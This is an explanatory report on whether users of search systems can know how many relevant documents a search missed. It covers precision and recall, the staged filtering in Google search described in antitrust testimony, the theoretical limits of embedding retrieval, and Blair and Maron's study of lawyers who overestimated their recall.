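# Whether Users of Search Systems Can Oversee All the Relevant Documents

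## What a search system does and what overseeing it would mean

Information retrieval is a field, shared between library science and computing, that studies how to find documents in large collections. Library catalogues, web search engines, the databases that lawyers search before a trial and the search box in a mail program are all retrieval systems. Their collections range from a few thousand documents to many billions. A person who searches usually reads a handful of documents and then acts on them, for example by buying a book, citing an article or filing a brief. Whether that person can oversee the larger set the handful came from depends on how the system selects documents and on what "oversee" means.

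### From a need to a ranked list

A search begins with something a person wants to know or do. In *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023) distinguish this information need from the request, which is all the system receives. The request consists of a few typed words, perhaps along with the person's location or earlier searches. Two people may both type "salsa", one looking for a recipe and the other for a dance class, and the system can't tell from the word alone which of these each person wants. People may also have only a vague idea of what they need.

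The system works on a collection, which is all the documents it could in principle return. Going through the whole collection for each request would take far too long, so the system searches an index, a record of the collection made beforehand. A common kind of index lists the documents that contain each word, much as a book's index lists pages. For the request "salsa lessons", the system then considers only the documents listed under those two words. It cannot return a document that is missing from the index, even if that document would have been useful.

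The candidates are the documents that match the request well enough for the system to consider. The system scores the candidates, sorts them by score and shows the highest, usually about ten to a page on the web. Web search engines score and sort in several stages, with fewer candidates at each. The top k are the k highest-ranked documents, where k is the number that the user or a program will look at. Many systems rank only a small portion at the top, as Diaz and colleagues note, though in theory a ranking orders the whole collection.

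The score is a guess at relevance. This report follows Blair and Maron (1985), who in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* count a document as relevant if the user who started the search judges it useful. The user makes that judgment after reading the document, but the system has to rank documents before the user has read anything. In *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, computer scientist Qingyao Ai (2026) describes relevance as both a judgment users make and a quantity systems have to estimate.

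Judging each document as either relevant or not is a simplification. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, an article on document search in lawsuits, call it a "convenient fiction" because it assumes that every document has a settled answer. The two standard measures of a search still depend on this simplification, because both require counting relevant documents.

### Precision and recall

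Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the search returned.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents returned}}{\text{all documents returned}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents returned}}{\text{all relevant documents in the collection}}$$

Blair and Maron also interpret precision as the probability that a returned document is relevant, and recall as the probability that a relevant document is returned.

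Suppose a local historian searches a newspaper archive for articles about a flood. The search returns 50 articles, and 40 of them are useful. The archive holds 200 useful articles in all. Precision is 40/50, or 80 percent. Recall is 40/200, or 20 percent, because the search missed 160 useful articles.

The historian can work out the precision by reading the 50 articles in an afternoon. Recall also depends on how many useful articles the archive holds, and the results don't show that number, which is 200. If the archive had held only 50 useful articles, the same list would have had a recall of 80 percent, and if it had held 2,000, the recall would have been 2 percent. The historian could see the same 50 articles in the same order in all three cases.

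Hoenkamp and Van Vugt (2001) point out in *The Influence of Recall Feedback in Information Retrieval on User Satisfaction* that users can judge precision but not recall. To judge recall, they would have to inspect the whole collection, and then they would no longer need the search system. The system cannot calculate the exact figure either, because it would need the user's judgment of documents it has not shown.

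High precision also does not indicate high recall, and raising one often lowers the other. If the historian's archive holds 100,000 articles, a system that returned all of them would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.2 percent. A system that returned only the articles most likely to be relevant might reach a precision of 100 percent but miss nearly all the relevant ones.

People can estimate recall by sampling the documents that the search left behind, though Grossman and Cormack warn that the margins of error are typically large. They also caution that a recall figure may describe only part of the search. In a lawsuit, a team may first filter the documents by keyword, then run software over what remains, then have lawyers read what the software picks out. If those steps keep 70, 80 and 75 percent of the relevant documents that reach them, the recall of the whole effort is 0.70 × 0.80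 × 0.75, or 42 percent, and a vendor who quotes only the software's 80 percent leaves out most of the relevant documents that were missed.

### Three things a searcher might want

Overseeing a search can mean inspecting every document the system considered. It can also mean checking the documents the system returned and discarding the bad ones. Or it can mean knowing how much the search left out, as a number or a rough share, perhaps without having seen any of it.

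The historian can thoroughly check the 50 articles that came back and find any that cover a different flood or mention the river only in passing. But like most searchers most of the time, the historian cannot use that check to see the other candidates or to learn that 160 useful articles are missing.

Inspecting every candidate soon becomes impossible. *Information Retrieval on the web and its evaluation* (2012) calculates how long it would take researchers to judge every document in a test collection. Even at a quick ten documents a minute, one person would need more than 1,600 hours, or about 42 full working weeks, to judge a million documents for a single topic. A request normally has far fewer candidates than the whole collection, but a common word on the web can still have far more than anybody could read.

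The candidates are only the documents that matched the request. In a system that matches words, a search for "flood" may miss an article that reports how "the river burst its banks". A historian who read every candidate would still miss that article and would still not know the recall. Even reading the whole collection leaves some doubt, because readers disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack estimate that an expert who judges every document achieves roughly 65 percent recall and 65 percent precision when measured against a second expert's independent judgments.

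Knowing how much is missing does not, in principle, require seeing all of it. A librarian who had sampled the archive could tell the historian that about 160 useful articles remain without being able to name them. Khanna (2025), in *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload*, asks for something of this kind on the web: how much of the available information is a person seeing while browsing? Khanna's answer is a score based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, so that similar texts lie close together. Write $r_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th result, $N$ for the number of results that the search engine will show if the user keeps turning pages, and $n$ for the number viewed so far. The completeness score is

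$$I_n = \cos\left(C,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right), \qquad C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i r_i$$

The weights $w_i$ can discount untrustworthy sites. The score compares the combined direction of the results the user has viewed with the combined direction of all the results. Khanna sets it at 0 before the user has viewed anything, and it is 1 once the user has viewed them all.

This score measures how typical the viewed results are of the full result list, which is different from recall. In Khanna's data, the list had a median length of 320 results. A relevant page that the engine left off the list does not contribute to $C$, so its absence cannot lower the score. If all 320 results had nearly the same content, the first one alone would score close to 1, whatever else existed on the web. A user could learn from the score that the first page of results is lopsided compared with the later pages, but not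 how much relevant material the later pages lack.

### One good document or all of them

How much the missing documents matter depends on the task. Hoenkamp and Van Vugt illustrate this with a Harry Potter book. Someone who wants to know whether the latest volume is out needs one page that answers the question, and a hundred more would add nothing. Someone who wants the lowest price on the web needs every shop that sells the book, because the shop that the search missed may be the cheapest. (Someone looking for a bookseller nearby is in between, and a few pages will do.)

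Librarians have long made a related distinction between known-item search, the attempt to find a particular document that the searcher knows exists, and subject search, the attempt to find whatever is available on a subject. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) traces this distinction to Don Swanson in 1972. In known-item search, the searcher recognizes success. When the right book appears, the search is over, and its recall for that need is 100 percent.

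Professional work often requires finding every relevant document. *Exploring Query Categorisation for Query Expansion* (2015) gives an example from the legal track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. The task was to find all documents that represent or mention a formal statement by a tobacco company's chief executive on the company's merger or acquisition policy. Doctors who gather the existing evidence on a treatment have a similar need. Missing a relevant document may have serious consequences for these searchers, whereas an irrelevant one takes some time to read.

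The reading can also take a long time. Diaz and colleagues describe an old measure that counts the irrelevant documents a searcher must pass to reach the last relevant one. If there are $m$ relevant documents and the last is at position $p_m$, the count is $p_m - m$. Suppose the historian's archive ranks all its articles, and the last of the 200 useful ones is at position 30,000. To find all 200, the historian would have to go through 29,800 useless articles, and would have no way of knowing that the last useful one was the last. Another reader who wanted just one account of the flood might have stopped at position 1.

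Hoenkamp and Van Vugt tested whether users care about recall when a system shows them a figure for it. They gave 32 people 24 search tasks each on a simulated search engine that always returned ten documents. Some tasks called for one document, some for several and some for all. On some result pages, a pie chart showed an invented figure for the share of the relevant documents that the engine had found.

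Whether the results met the need mattered most. Average satisfaction with the documents was 9.2 on an 11-point scale when they did and 4.2 when they did not. When a task called for one document and the results contained it, 93 percent of responses were to stop searching. When a task called for all documents, 44.5 percent were to continue, even where the researchers had meant the results to be sufficient. This was reasonable, since ten results were unlikely to be all the relevant documents. The chart had little effect overall and did not change whether people continued searching. But when a task called for all documents and the results seemed to meet the need, satisfaction was higher with a large slice than with a small one (9.9 against 9.0). The people who responded to the figure were therefore those who needed every document, and they could not find out that it was false.

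This was a small study, mostly of the experimenters' acquaintances, and it measured satisfaction. A person can be satisfied with 40 good articles and still lack the other 160. Hoenkamp and Van Vugt conclude that recall may be a valid measure for people who build and compare search systems but a poor measure of quality as users perceive it.

Others have questioned whether recall is worth measuring at all. William Cooper argued in the 1960s that satisfaction depends on how many documents the user wants, which may be fewer than all of them. *Against Recall*, a 2009 essay by Justin Zobel, Alistair Moffat and Laurence Park, disputes several of the usual justifications for recall. A reply on the search blog The Noisy Channel, *in defense of recall* (2009), grants that precision matters more for a ranked list but defends recall for the whole task, which may take many searches. It argues that precision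 saves the searcher effort, while recall helps make the outcome correct.

Diaz and colleagues offer a defense that applies even to people who want only one document. Documents that are relevant to a request are not equally useful to everyone who might make it. One reader may have already seen some of them, while another needs the single page that settles a dispute. With $m$ relevant documents there are $2^m - 1$ possible users, one for each nonempty combination of documents that someone might find useful, so three relevant documents allow for seven users. The worst-served user is the one who can use only the relevant document that the system ranked lowest. Ranking that document higher helps both this user and a searcher who needs every relevant document. A person who needs one document can therefore tolerate a low ranking for some relevant documents only when any of several would do.

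When a program does the reading, the kind of task can also change without the user noticing. *Analytical Search* (2026), a proposal for systems that gather evidence and reason from it, puts recall ahead of precision at the retrieval stage. Ranking for the top k made sense when a person was expected to look through a few results. When the system does the analysis, missing a piece of evidence often does more harm than retrieving a moderate number of irrelevant documents, which later steps can filter out. A document that looks only weakly relevant on its own may be essential when combined with another. A user who would once have been satisfied with a few good links may then rely on an answer that required finding nearly all the relevant documents. As Qingyao Ai observes, a model now often reads the retrieved text before a person does, or instead of one, and a user who reads only the finished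 answer has not checked even the documents that the search returned.

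## How billions of documents become ten results

A search engine discards nearly every document without examining it closely. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president who led the company's search quality team, testified about this process on October 18, 2023, in the US government's antitrust case against Google. He said the web has trillions of pages and Google's index has hundreds of billions. For a single request, he said, the system retrieves tens of thousands of the indexed pages, scores several hundred in detail and shows a page of results, traditionally ten links.

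### From the web to the results page

Google leaves some pages out of its index before anyone searches. Nayak gave several reasons for this in his testimony, recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023). Much of the web is spam. Machines, storage and network capacity cost money, and a program that visits a website too often can overwhelm it. The number of documents in the index has fallen at times because pages grew longer and Google stored more information about each one. The index can also be out of date. CNN's home page changes about every 15 minutes and an old blog post may never change, so Google has to estimate how often to revisit each page.

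Google has compared its index with that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to see how much its own covers. It took a large sample of requests, collected the pages that Bing returned and checked how many were in Google's index, then did the same in reverse. Google had most of Bing's results, while Bing lacked a meaningful share of Google's. The gap was wider for rare requests, since they may depend on one particular page that few other people want. This account comes from Nayak's testimony for Google, which had an interest in showing that its index was better. The comparison also does not cover pages missing from both indexes.

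Nayak described the next cut in testimony recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). For the query "salsa lessons", the system goes down the index's lists for the two words and keeps the pages that are on both. Because the lists are too long to go through in full, Google puts the pages that are likely to be good near the top and stops once it has retrieved tens of thousands. At that point, Nayak said, "you hope that you have enough documents."

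Nayak also agreed that a simple request could match ten million pages. If the system stopped at 50,000, it would consider only 0.5 percent of them. A user who wanted to inspect every match could not get the full list, because the system never makes one.

The system then scores the tens of thousands of candidates using their fit to the topic, their apparent quality, the user's location and earlier users' clicks. It keeps the top few hundred, and machine-learning models adjust their scores. Khanna's median result list of 320 is about the length one would expect from such a system. One of these models, RankEmbed, also helps with retrieval by comparing embeddings, so it can find candidates that the word lists miss. But as Nayak said, "unless we retrieve the right documents, you can't score them."

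Google's engineers can see more of this than users can. *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of a conversation with an expert witness, describes an internal tool that Nayak opened during the call. It listed the ten links for a request, with each link's score on every main measure. Engineers can use these scores to work out why one link outranked another, but the tool has no scores for a relevant page that the system never retrieved. Nayak also said that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a larger role, so the stages may have changed since the 2023 testimony.

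### What AI answers draw on

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above some of its search results. In its September 2025 ruling on how to restore competition in search, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google produces these summaries by having a language model condense the results of a search. Because the summary comes last, it cannot include anything the earlier stages lost.

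Chatbots can also search the web to keep their answers accurate and current, a practice engineers call grounding. The chatbot turns the user's question into search requests, sends them to a search engine and gives the results to its language model. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that the model reads roughly the first ten links.

Google uses a system called FastSearch to ground its Gemini models. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but the court found that its results are of lower quality. It relies on RankEmbed, which works well on common requests but can do poorly on rare ones, according to U.S. Department of Justice notes. Gaps in an index also matter most for rare requests, so an AI answer to an unusual question may suffer from both problems.

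Other companies can buy grounding from Google through its cloud service. To protect its intellectual property, Google gives them information from the search results but not the ranked results themselves, so they cannot go through the list of documents as a person using the search engine can.

### How the losses multiply

The multiplication in the earlier lawsuit example applies to any search in stages. Write $R_0$ for the number of relevant documents in the collection and $R_i$ for the number that remain after stage $i$ of $m$ stages. Then

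$$\text{recall} = \frac{R_m}{R_0} = \frac{R_1}{R_0} \times \frac{R_2}{R_1} \times \cdots \times \frac{R_m}{R_{m-1}}$$

Everything between $R_0$ and $R_m$ cancels, so the formula is exact, provided each fraction counts only the relevant documents that reached that stage. It doesn't matter whether the stages make similar mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 pages on the web are relevant to a request. The index contains 90 percent of them, or 900. Retrieval finds 80 percent of those, or 720, and the first round of scoring keeps 70 percent of those, or 504. Each stage seems to do fairly well, but the overall recall is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Perfect scoring could raise recall to at most 0.72, because 280 of the relevant pages never reach that stage.

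Showing ten results then reduces recall far more than all the earlier stages together. Even if all ten are relevant, the user sees 10 of the 1,000 relevant pages, a recall of 1 percent. A user who looks past the first ten results can find some of the other 494 relevant pages that remain, but not the 496 that earlier stages dropped.

Someone who needs only one relevant page is in a much better position. If any of five pages would do and each has an independent 50 percent chance of getting through, at least one gets through 97 percent of the time. But the chances may not be independent. If all five use a technical term where the user typed an everyday word, the system may lose them all. The user's chances therefore depend on whether the system loses relevant documents more or less at random or keeps losing the same kinds.

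### Matching words and matching meaning

According to the call notes, Google's traditional approach to ranking was in the style of BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the request. A document scores higher if it contains the requested words often, and rare words count more than common ones. BM25 also adjusts for length, since a long document will contain more words of every kind. The method is fast and easy to check, because a person can see which words matched, but it still misses the historian's article about the river that burst its banks.

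Embedding search can find that article. A model reads each document in advance and turns it into a list of $d$ numbers, and it does the same with the request when the request arrives. The score is the inner product of the two lists:

$$\langle u, v \rangle = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \cdots + u_d v_d$$

Most systems scale every embedding to length 1. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the request's embedding $u$ and the document's embedding $v$, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the model has learned that floods and burst river banks are related, an article about burst banks scores highly for a request about floods, even if it doesn't contain the word "flood".

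On ordinary questions, either method can lose very little. *The 99% Success Paradox*, a comparison of 41 retrieval systems from three decades, reports results on MS MARCO, a widely used test collection. When each system picked 1,000 passages per question, recall was 85.7 percent for BM25 and 98.7 percent for SimLM, an embedding model. These figures count only the passages that the test's makers marked as relevant. They also cover a single stage that may keep 1,000 passages, so they don't measure gaps in an index or the effect of a user looking at only ten.

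### A limit on what embeddings can return

An embedding model has to place each document at one point, though people may want that document in combination with many different others. With short embeddings, some combinations are impossible to return. For example, embeddings of two numbers, scaled to length 1, are points on a circle. If four documents lie on the circle and a request, also a point on the circle, returns the nearest two, those two are always neighbors. Four documents form six pairs, but only four of the pairs are neighbors, so no request can return the other two pairs, wherever the documents are on the circle. With three numbers, the documents can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and then every pair has a request that returns it.

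Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general limit of this kind. Let $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ be the embeddings of $n$ documents, all of length 1, and let $S$ be a set of $k$ of them. A request $u_S$ of length 1 returns $S$ with margin $\gamma$ if every document in $S$ scores at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it:

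$$\langle u_S, v_i \rangle - \langle u_S, v_j \rangle \ge 2\gamma \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ is in } S \text{ and } j \text{ is not}$$

Suppose that every possible set of $k$ documents has such a request. The number of these sets is $\binom{n}{k}$, and the theorem states that

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log (1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

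The proof shows that the requests have to lie some distance apart, and then counts how many fit into the available space. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$. Some document $i$ is in $S$ but not in $T$, and some document $j$ is in $T$ but not in $S$. The request for $S$ has to score $i$ above $j$ by at least $2\gamma$, and the request for $T$ has to do the opposite. Adding the two conditions gives

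$$\langle u_S - u_T,\ v_i - v_j \rangle \ge 4\gamma$$

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and $v_i - v_j$ has a length of at most 2, so the two requests are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ centered on the requests therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Volume in $d$ dimensions is proportional to the $d$-th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ small ones, which is the bound.

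Weller and colleagues work out the minimum embedding length for collections of different sizes. They set $\gamma$ to 0.1, a score gap of 0.2, which they consider roughly standard for models in use. A collection of a million documents has about $2.8 \times 10^{53}$ different sets of ten. Dividing the natural logarithm of that number, about 123, by the natural logarithm of 11, about 2.4, gives just over 51, so an embedding needs at least 52 numbers. The minimum is 12 for sets of 2, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

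Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The bound is therefore no obstacle to returning any set of ten documents, which requires only 100 numbers even in a collection of 100 billion. It becomes an obstacle when someone needs an exact set of a thousand documents.

The result depends on the margin. If a system could rely on arbitrarily small differences in score, embeddings of $2k$ numbers would be enough to return any $k$ documents from a collection of any size. (One way is to place the documents along the curve $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \cos kt, \sin kt)$, scaled to length 1. For any $k$ of them, some request gives those $k$ the same score and every other document a lower one.) But real systems round their embeddings to save space, and real text is messy, so tiny differences in score are of little use.

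It is also unclear how often the limit affects anybody. The theorem applies when a system must be able to return every possible set of documents, and nobody would ask for most of those sets. Weller and colleagues point to QUEST, a test with 3,357 requests and 20 relevant documents per request. Its 325,000 documents can form about $7 \times 10^{91}$ sets of 20. They take this as a sign that tests examine too few combinations, but it could equally be a sign that a useful system needs to return only a tiny fraction of them.

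Weller and colleagues reply that requests are becoming more varied. A request such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels" joins two groups of books that have little in common, and AI agents now send requests with five or more conditions. The theorem shows that when embeddings are too short, no request can retrieve some sets of documents, but Weller and colleagues cannot tell in advance which sets these are.

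The bound also doesn't apply to a system that is allowed to make some mistakes. An early stage that passes on thousands of candidates only has to include the relevant documents among them, because a later stage can remove the rest.

### Testing the limit

To test what embeddings can do under the best conditions, Weller and colleagues used no text. They gave each document and each request its own list of numbers and used a standard training procedure to adjust the numbers directly, so that every pair of documents would be the top two results for some request. They added documents until the procedure failed. The largest number of documents that worked grew roughly with the cube of the embedding's length. Extrapolating to lengths they did not test suggests a limit of about 500,000 documents for embeddings of 512 numbers, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096.

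These limits are much tighter than the theorem's. For 100 documents, the theorem requires at least 4 numbers, while the procedure needed more than 18. But the procedure's failure doesn't prove that no solution exists. The curve of cosines and sines works for any number of documents with four numbers, though with very small margins. The experiment measures what training can find, which matters more to people who build search systems than what is possible in principle.

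Weller and colleagues then tested real models on a collection called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each about an invented person and the things that person likes. The 1,000 requests all take the form "who likes X?", and each has exactly two relevant documents. All the relevant documents come from a group of 46, the smallest group with enough pairs (1,035) to give each request a different one.

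A person could answer these questions with the find command in a word processor. The embedding models struggled to reach 20 percent recall even when they could return 100 documents. In a smaller version with only the 46 documents, the best model had recall below 60 percent in its top two results, and none found every relevant document even when it could return 20 of the 46. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full collection.

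The way the models learn to turn text into embeddings also seems to contribute to their failure. The theorem does not explain the failure, because the models had far more room than the task required. The training procedure without text fitted all the pairs of 46 documents into 12 numbers, whereas the tested models have between 1,024 and 4,096. Unfamiliar material does not seem to be the cause either. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples with other attributes, its recall in the top ten rose from near zero to only 2.8 percent.

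Other kinds of systems did better on LIMIT, each at a price:

- BM25 in effect uses a very long embedding, with one number for every word in the vocabulary. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89 percent. The score of one embedding model, Qwen3, fell by 39 percent.
- Models that store several embeddings for each document scored well above those that store one, but were far from perfect. It is unclear how well they would handle requests that involve instructions or reasoning.
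- A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received all 46 documents and all 1,000 requests at once and answered every one correctly. Reading the documents along with the request works very well, but doing so for a whole collection would take too long, so a system can only do this with documents that an earlier stage has found.

A search engine can combine these methods, as Google does with its word lists and RankEmbed, so a document has more than one way to become a candidate.

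### Documents that are hard to reach

LIMIT shows that some requests fail. A system may also rarely return some documents, whatever the request. In 2008, Azzopardi and Vinay introduced a measure called retrievability, which is how easily a search system can bring up a given document. To measure it, researchers send a system many simulated requests and record which documents appear near the top. They can then calculate how unequal retrievability is across documents, using the same statistic that economists use for income inequality.

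Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, apply the idea to embedding search. They took a random sample of 7 million entries from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and other things, and kept those with an English Wikipedia page. The first paragraph of each page serves as a document, and the requests for it come from other entries that Wikidata links to its entry. For example, Wikidata might link a church to Romanesque architecture, so a request consisting of the paragraph about Romanesque architecture should bring up the church.

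For each request, they put the church in a pool with 799 other documents that have no direct link to Romanesque architecture. The model ranks all 800, and the church scores a hit if it is among the top 50. The Retrieval Probability Score of a document $x$ is its share of hits over the set $T_x$ of its linked entries:

$$\text{RPS}_{50}(x) = \frac{1}{|T_x|} \sum_{t \in T_x} \text{Hit}_{50}(x, t)$$

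A score of 0.2 means the model found the document for one in five of its requests. A model that ranked the pool at random would score 50/800, or about 0.06.

Taghavi and colleagues report an average score of about 0.11 for Contriever, an older embedding model, which is less than twice the chance level. Another of their results implies an average of 0.23. They tested whether a program could predict the scores and compared it with a rule that always predicts zero, whose average error equals the average score. They do not explain the difference between the two figures. The table uses the higher set of figures because they can be worked out for all eight models. Its last column gives the share of documents with a score below 0.33.

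| Embedding model | Average score | Multiple of chance | Documents with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.23 | 3.7 | 75% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 73% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.26 | 4.2 | 72% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.28 | 4.5 | 68% |
| GritLM-7B | 0.28 | 4.5 | 67% |
| Reason-Embed | 0.29 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Jina-v3 | 0.34 | 5.4 | 55% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 0.50 | 8.0 | 27% |

All the models do better than chance, but seven of the eight miss a typical document for most of its requests. This doesn't mean that most real searches fail, because the test counts any kind of link in Wikidata. A politician's page may have to come up for a general paragraph about the politician's country, though few people asking about the country would mind if it didn't. But in a real index, a document competes with far more than 799 others, many of them on the same topic. The scores are more useful for comparing models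 and documents than for estimating how much a search misses.

Documents with low scores, which a model rarely finds, tend to lie in the same regions of its embedding space. Taghavi and colleagues trained small programs to predict a document's score from its embedding alone, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. The programs also sorted documents into low, middle and high scores, and were right 66 to 80 percent of the time. This accuracy is less impressive for models with mostly low scores. For Contriever, the program was right 80 percent of the time, but always answering "low" would have been right 75 percent.

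Someone who runs a search system could use such a program to find documents at risk of being missed before anyone searches for them. It is less certain that the predictions hold for real requests. Taghavi and colleagues compared the relevant documents that a model found in standard tests with the relevant documents it missed. In some tests, the documents it found mentioned things with higher predicted scores, but in others the documents it missed did.

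Taghavi and colleagues also built a repair system called ARGUS, which picks out the names in each document and predicts a score for each name. For each name that scores below 0.3, ARGUS searches a collection of Wikipedia first paragraphs and takes the two best matches. It either adds each paragraph to a separate copy of the document or has a language model write one new copy with short explanations after the names. The index keeps the original alongside the copies, so the document has more than one chance of appearing in the results.

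They tried this with all eight models on three sets of difficult tests and scored the results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. Adding whole paragraphs raised the average score by 3.4 points on BRIGHT, 6.8 on ImpliRet and 1.7 on RAR-b. The language model's copies raised it by 2.4, 2.2 and 1.8 points, respectively.

Some of this gain might come from having more text in the index, so Taghavi and colleagues tested adding random Wikipedia paragraphs instead. On three of the BRIGHT tests, this raised ReasonIR's score only from 15.7 to 16.0. The score rose to 17.2 when they explained randomly chosen names, 19.7 when they explained every name, and 21.1 when they explained only the names the program had flagged. Both the explanations and the choice of names therefore seem to help.

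The evidence for choosing names is weaker with BGE-M3, because the program flagged 95 percent of the names in BRIGHT for that model, so the flagged names were almost the same as the full set. Over all ten BRIGHT tests, adding paragraphs raised ReasonIR's score for the top ten results from 15.0 to 21.4 out of 100, which still leaves much to be done.

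## Why searchers believe they have found most of what exists

A results page does not show which relevant documents the earlier stages lost. Searchers still have to decide when they have found enough, and Blair and Maron tested how well two experienced lawyers could judge this. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents, but Blair and Maron estimated that they had found 20 percent on average, and probably less.

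### The lawyers' search

*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), a retrospective on the study, describes the lawsuit behind it. San Francisco had sued the engineering contractors that built the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, the regional railway, over delays and cost overruns. One defendant had stored just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM search program. Users typed words joined with "and", "or" or "not", and STAIRS returned every document that met the condition. The case had just settled when the test began, but the searchers worked as they would have before a trial.

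The two lead defense lawyers wrote 51 requests. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and the program, turned these into queries and sent the lawyers copies of the documents they found. The lawyers graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. They had said beforehand that they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents to defend the case. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed the search had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents. Every search took more than one query, and many went through ten or more revisions.

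Blair and Maron measured 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79 percent and recall 20 percent. Only one request passed the lawyers' recall threshold, at 78.7 percent, and the next best reached 50 percent. For nine requests, every document retrieved was relevant, but recall ranged from 2.8 to 18.9 percent. A lawyer who found every result relevant had no way to tell that most of the relevant documents were missing.

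The searches did better with vital documents, but the lawyers wanted all of them. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports an average recall of 48.2 percent for vital documents, give or take 14.8 points. That average excludes 13 requests for which nobody found any vital documents, either in the results or in the later samples. If each of those requests had at least one vital document in the collection, the average falls to 32.6 percent.

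### Counting what the lawyers had missed

To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the lawyers had never seen. A typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25 to 0.5 percent of the collection. A random sample of 400 documents would contain one or two of them, and the lawyers might already have found those. When Blair and Maron tried random sampling as a check, they found no relevant documents that the lawyers had missed.

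The evaluators sampled from the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents that the search had missed. Suppose a query required four words, A, B, C and D. STAIRS would not return a document that contained A, B and C but not D, though it might well be about the same subject. The evaluators could use STAIRS to retrieve those documents, then the ones with A, B and D but not C, and so on. A query of $n$ words gives $2^n - 2$ groups in which at least one word is present and at least one is absent, so four words give 14 groups. The groups don't overlap, and none contains a document that the original query returned. The evaluators also added synonyms to the queries to find documents that used other words.

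The evaluators then drew random samples from these groups and sent them to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyers received hundreds of documents a day and did not know which came from their own searches and which from the samples, so they had no reason to grade the samples differently. The evaluators used the share of relevant documents in each sample to estimate how many the whole group contained.

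The 20 percent is an upper estimate because this method doesn't count relevant documents outside the groups. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the relevant documents that the searches missed. If they had found exactly half, true recall would have been about 11 percent. Sampling error could also have made the estimate too low, but the margin of error on the average was 4.9 points, far too small to bring it near 75 percent.

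The result also depends on the lawyers' judgments. Each lawyer judged documents for their own requests, so the reliability of those judgments depended on whether each lawyer was consistent, rather than on how often two experts disagree, which Grossman and Cormack estimated. The evaluators sent some sets of documents to the lawyers again, often weeks later. The lawyers moved a few documents from one grade to the next, but they never changed a document from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse.

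### Words that nobody could foresee

One request was for everything about a certain accident. The paralegals searched for "accident" together with the names of people and places. People critical of the event did call it an accident, but those involved, who were perhaps to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One letter referred to "the subject of your last letter", and the minutes of one meeting began, "We all know why we're here". Other relevant documents discussed only the technical causes or were written before the accident.

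Another request concerned "trap correction". The evaluators found that some writers called the same thing the "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". They learned the name of its inventor, whose own documents called it the "Roman circle method". Searching for that phrase led them to more documents, and then to tests in another city, where everyone called the system the "air truck". This search took more than 40 hours, and Blair and Maron stopped only because they ran out of time.

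Many of the obstacles to finding documents were more ordinary. Documents relevant to "steel quantity" gave the number of girders and beams without using the word "steel" or "quantity". Some writers misspelled "gauge" as "guage". For one request, the searchers had used 3 key terms, and the evaluators later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. For another, the evaluators added 44 terms to the original 4.

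Furnas, Landauer, Gomez and Dumais called this difficulty the vocabulary problem in a 1987 article. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* examined the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use and found surprisingly large variation. Training does not remove this variation. Cyril Cleverdon, who ran several early tests of search systems, estimated that two experienced indexers describing the same document with the same list of approved terms may share only 30 percent of their terms, and that two professional searchers putting the same question to the same database may share only 40 percent of their results.

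The lawyers and paralegals had seen every document before, having spent a year selecting the collection from a larger set. This familiarity was little help in searching, because people usually remember the gist of a text and forget its wording, and searching STAIRS required the wording. The lawyers could not produce the words that would retrieve a useful document, though they could reliably recognize one when they saw it.

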